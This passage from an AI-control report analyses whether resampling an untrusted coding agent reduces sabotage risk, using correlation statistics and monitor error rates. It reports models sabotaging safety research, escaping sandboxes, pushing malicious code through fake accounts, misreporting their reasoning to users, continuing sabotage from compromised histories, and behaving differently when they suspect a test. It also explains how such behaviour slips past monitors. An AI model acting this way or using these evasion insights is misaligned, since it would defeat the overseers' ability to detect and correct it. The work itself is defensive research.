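The consequences of a catch could also affect whether an attack is worthwhile. In a simple model, Avenhaus shows that obeying the rules is the better choice if the chance of escaping detection is below

1 / (1 + d/b)

where d is the gain from an undetected violation and b is the penalty for a detected one. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the inspector has to detect more than 90% of violations. If there is no penalty, any chance of escape makes a violation worthwhile. The company doesn't know what its agent would count as a gain or a penalty, so it can't base a guarantee on deterrence.

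Finally, the company has to recognise that it has caught an attack. If the engineer records a deliberate flaw as an ordinary bug, fixes it and lets the agent continue, the catch does nothing to prevent the next attack. An agent that attacks on every task would soon produce a suspicious pattern of such flaws, but with three attacks and a 5% catch rate, the company has less than a 1% chance of catching more than one. It therefore has to decide in advance how to respond to a single serious flaw it can't explain.

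## How can one test for variation, and what can be done where there is none?

The company can test whether its agent's decision to attack varies if it takes at least two samples per task and can recognise an attack.

### Drawing twice on many tasks

To run the test, the company collects many tasks, draws two patches for each with the settings it uses in the live service, and checks every patch carefully. It records the attack rate m, which is the share of all patches that are attacks, and c, the share of tasks on which both patches are attacks. Rearranging the earlier formula for two attacks gives the correlation:

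r = (c − m²) / (m(1 − m))

Suppose 1,000 tasks give these counts:

| Attacks among the two patches | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Two | 55 |
| One | 90 |
| None | 855 |

The 2,000 patches include 200 attacks, so m = 0.1 and c = 0.055. If the draws had nothing to do with each other, both would be attacks on only about 10 tasks (m² = 0.01). The correlation is therefore

r = (0.055 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

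This matches the strongly uneven policy. With a perfect monitor, a second draw would cut the risk from 10% to 5.5%. An estimate from 1,000 tasks would fall within about 0.09 of the true r 95% of the time.

Two draws per task aren't enough to determine the risk after five, because policies with the same m and r can have different five-draw risks. The company can measure that risk directly by drawing up to five patches per task and stopping at the first harmless one. Under the strongly uneven policy, this takes about 1,220 patches for 1,000 tasks, since most tasks need just one.

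The company would learn much less from 2,000 patches if it drew 100 for each of 20 tasks. The correlation describes how p differs from task to task, and 20 tasks provide only 20 values of p. Under the all-or-nothing policy, the agent has a 12% chance of attacking on none of the 20 tasks. The company would then see 2,000 harmless patches and could not calculate r, because m would be zero.

A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish shows how little the extra draws add. For estimating the average attack rate, n draws on one task are worth

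n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent draws. At r = 0.5, 100 draws on one task are worth about two. Twenty such tasks are therefore worth about 40 independent draws, while two draws on each of 1,000 tasks are worth about 1,333. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the same formula to measure how often AI judges share one another's mistakes, and found that the estimate settled by about 200 items. The company would need far more tasks if attacks are rare. At m = 0.001, 1,000 tasks would produce about two attacks, too few to estimate r.

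### Drawing many times on one task

Drawing many samples is worthwhile when one task, perhaps the invoice bug, matters more than the rest. Suppose the company draws 20 patches for it and all 20 are attacks. If p were 0.86, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰), so the company can say with 95% confidence that p is above 0.86. By the same reasoning, if all 20 patches were harmless, the company could say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.14.

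| Attacks in 20 draws | p, with 95% confidence | Risk with five draws and a perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.14 | below about 0.00005 |
| 10 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.001 to 0.20 |
| 20 | above 0.86 | above 0.47 |

Twenty harmless patches would therefore strongly support resampling on this task, and 20 attacks would be a good reason to stop relying on it. The company would need 299 attacks in a row to conclude that p is above 0.99. If it chose the task because an earlier patch was an attack, it should leave that patch out of the count.

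### What the test can miss

The company can count only the attacks it recognises. Suppose the agent follows the all-or-nothing policy, so r = 1, but the checker misses half of the attacks at random. The company would measure m = 0.05 and c = 0.025, which gives r = 0.47. A second draw would seem to halve the risk even though it doesn't reduce it.

Real checkers' errors aren't entirely random. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automatic answer checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to the same question, though the difficulty of the questions may partly explain this. If the checker misses every attack on certain tasks, those tasks will look safe no matter how many patches the company draws.

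A model's explanations can also mislead the checker. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the transcript included the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results. The company's engineers should therefore judge each patch before they read the agent's account of it.

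False alarms also distort r. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for sabotage of safety research, and every flag they reviewed by hand was a mistake by the automated judge. An r calculated from such flags would measure the judge's mistakes rather than the agent's behavior.

Even a perfect checker can't find attacks on tasks that aren't in the test. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like its own and found only the four it already knew about, which involved seven runs. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have about a 1 in 69,000 chance of containing one of the seven. Anthropic's tests before release had also missed the problem, and had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Jones and colleagues' method of forecasting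 from a small test set can help with rare inputs, but only if the test set resembles future tasks.

The agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. In UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), all four models could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked to. Souly and Kirk's team had tried to prevent this by copying the tools and prompts of a real coding assistant. The copy was convincing on ordinary coding tasks, where the best model identified the simulated transcript only 62% of the time. But the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios by how sensitive the tasks were, so a dangerous task may look like a test even in a realistic setting.

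Suppose the agent attacks whenever it believes a task is real, and it reaches that belief in 30% of test samples. The test gives an attack probability of p = 0.3, so five samples would all be attacks only about 0.2% of the time. In the live service, the agent always believes the task is real, so p is 1 and all five samples are attacks. The test results varied because the agent's belief about its situation varied, while its rule for attacking stayed the same.

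A model that suspects a situation is fake can also behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated security challenges, models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they believed something was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it believed the systems were real but the people were bots or actors. A test could therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

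The company can avoid part of this problem by testing on real tasks, where the agent has no artificial surroundings to notice. It runs the agent as usual, draws a second patch from the same starting point, and checks both without executing the second. But the first patch may do harm if the company executes it before checking it, and real tasks include few of the rare cases that matter most.

### Rewording the task

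If r is close to 1, or all 20 draws on the invoice task are attacks, the company has to change something other than the number of samples. It can test any change by drawing one patch as usual and a second with the change. The share of tasks on which both are attacks is the risk that would remain with a perfect monitor.

One option is to reword the bug report in several equivalent ways and draw a patch for each version, much as data diversity does for ordinary programs. This can create variation in an agent whose decision is fixed for any one wording, but only if the decision depends on a cue that rewording can remove, such as a trigger word. If each of five versions independently has a 30% chance of removing the cue, all five patches are attacks 17% of the time (0.7⁵). But if the agent attacks because the repair involves access rules, every faithful version of the report keeps that feature,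 and all five patches are attacks.

In the 2026 replays, wording changed Mythos 5's answers more easily than its actions. Anthropic found that the model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question came as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. As described earlier, its actions barely changed with clearer evidence that its targets were real.

Explicit prohibitions worked much better on Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. But a prohibition changes the content of the instructions, so it isn't an equivalent wording. It may have little effect on an agent that already knows its users would reject the harm. The company should add one anyway, since doing so takes almost no effort, but it shouldn't assume the result holds for a deliberate attacker.

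### Restarting before the agent has a plan

Restarting from an earlier point creates variation if the agent commits to an attack partly by chance during a run. In the earlier fifty-step example, five complete runs would all be attacks only about 0.2% of the time, compared with 23% for five samples of the last step. However, the complete runs take 250 steps instead of 54. If the task always leads the agent to the same plan, the company pays for the extra steps and gains nothing.

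None of the four Claude models in UK AISI's evaluation began sabotage from a fresh start, but three sometimes continued it when given a history in which sabotage was already under way. Another model wrote these histories, and the researchers cut them off at various points and let each Claude model continue. Mythos Preview carried on with the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

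A compromised history can also make the output harder to judge. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage after a history that included reasoning about it, what it told the user didn't match its own reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Restarting from an earlier point in the history may therefore both lower the attack rate and make patches easier for a company's monitor to judge.

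Anthropic's experiment with permission to stop also supports acting early. The researchers told the internal research model that it could end its task without penalty if its environment had failed. When they restarted it just after it had found its target gone, it gave up within four turns in every replay. When they restarted it later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. At that rate, five replays from the later point would all continue past ten turns about 8% of the time. The option to stop also has to work. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the testing software kept it running.

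Going back a few steps isn't always enough. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 acted outside its test environment more often when restarted from the earlier of two points, even though it had done no harm by then. The company therefore can't assume that the last harmless step came before the decision to attack. If practical, it should restart from the original task, with a clean folder and none of the agent's notes.

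### Asking a different model

A second model can produce a harmless patch even if the first agent's decision never varies. The company doesn't need variation within either model, but it does need the two to attack on different tasks. If they attack on shares m₁ and m₂ of tasks, the chance that both attack on the same task is

c = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where φ is the correlation between their attacks. With m₁ = m₂ = 0.1, the risk is 1% if φ is 0 and 10% if φ is 1.

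Nobody has measured φ for deliberate attacks, but Kohli measured it for mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi took their figure of nine judges worth about two votes from that paper. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged how pairs of sentences were related. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli compared every model's answer with the majority view of 100 people and recorded whether it was wrong. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. By Kish's formula, the nine judges were worth

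9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Choosing models from different developers barely helped. Two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for models from different developers. The most highly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the question for all the judges, or raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5, left the panel's value almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94 votes. By a rougher estimate, ten human judges were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across the three sets of items that Kohli used.

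If attacks were as correlated as these mistakes, two models with attack rates of 10% would both attack on 4.5% of tasks. Two draws from the strongly uneven agent would both be attacks on 5.5% of tasks, so a second model would be only slightly better than a second draw. With the all-or-nothing policy, a second draw leaves the risk at 10%, but a second model would cut it by more than half.

Tan and colleagues found a much smaller overlap, 9.6%, between two models' self-consistent errors, but they measured something different. They counted only cases in which both models consistently gave the same wrong answer, and their questions had many possible wrong answers. Kohli counted any error by both models, and the judges had only two or three labels to choose from. Kohli's measure fits the company's problem better, because the company is in trouble whenever both patches are attacks, even if the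 attacks differ. But neither study shows how often two models would choose to attack on the same task.

Anthropic's replays come closer to that question, because all nine models faced the same decisions. The approximate rates at which they proceeded with the harmful step were:

| Transcript | Model that wrote it | Lowest of the other eight | Highest of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 77% | 0% (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) | 47% |
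| Internal research model | nearly 100% | 15% (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) | nearly 100% (Opus 4.7 and Opus 5) |
| Opus 4.7 | 83% | 18% (Mythos 5.1) | 80% |

On each transcript, at least one other model from the same developer usually declined. The choice of model matters a lot, though, since Opus 5 had the lowest rate on one transcript and the highest on another. The comparison is also biased in favor of the other models, because the researchers chose these transcripts for having the original model go wrong in them.

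The second model should start from the task, without the first agent's transcript. Otherwise it may inherit a plan it would not have made itself. UK AISI had this situation, among others, in mind when it designed its test of compromised histories.

### Handing the step to a weaker but trusted source

The remaining option is to take the step away from the untrusted agent. One of the company's engineers, or an older model the company has reason to trust, writes the patch instead. This needs no variation, so it works even at p = 1. It assumes that the replacement is trustworthy and can do the work, and that the company knows which steps to hand over.

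The third assumption is the hardest to meet. Suppose the all-or-nothing agent would attack on 100 of 1,000 tasks. If the company hands over to the trusted model only the tasks whose first patch scores above 0.8, as in the running example, 80 attacks remain. Instead, it could decide in advance to hand over every task that changes access rules. If there are 150 of these and they include 90 of the 100 dangerous tasks, only 10 attacks remain, and the result doesn't depend on the monitor. However, this reduces capability. If the trusted model can fix only 60% of the bugs in those 150 tasks, people have to fix the other 60.

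An older or weaker model isn't necessarily trustworthy. Anthropic ran simulated tasks that a model could complete only by testing or crossing the limits of its restricted environment. Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 56%, while the much newer Mythos 5.1 never tried. In the simulated security challenges, the older models took severely harmful actions less often, in 27% of runs for Sonnet 4.6 and 21% for Opus 4.6, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1. The company therefore needs evidence of how the replacement model behaves on the kind of step it will take over.

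A model too weak to write the patch may still help to check it. Tan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect self-consistent errors in the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A classifier that used only the Qwen model's internal activity scored 0.825, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the internal activity of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as it read the same answers raised the score to 0.845, and using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead raised it to 0.879. The errors were factual mistakes, not attacks designed to escape detection.
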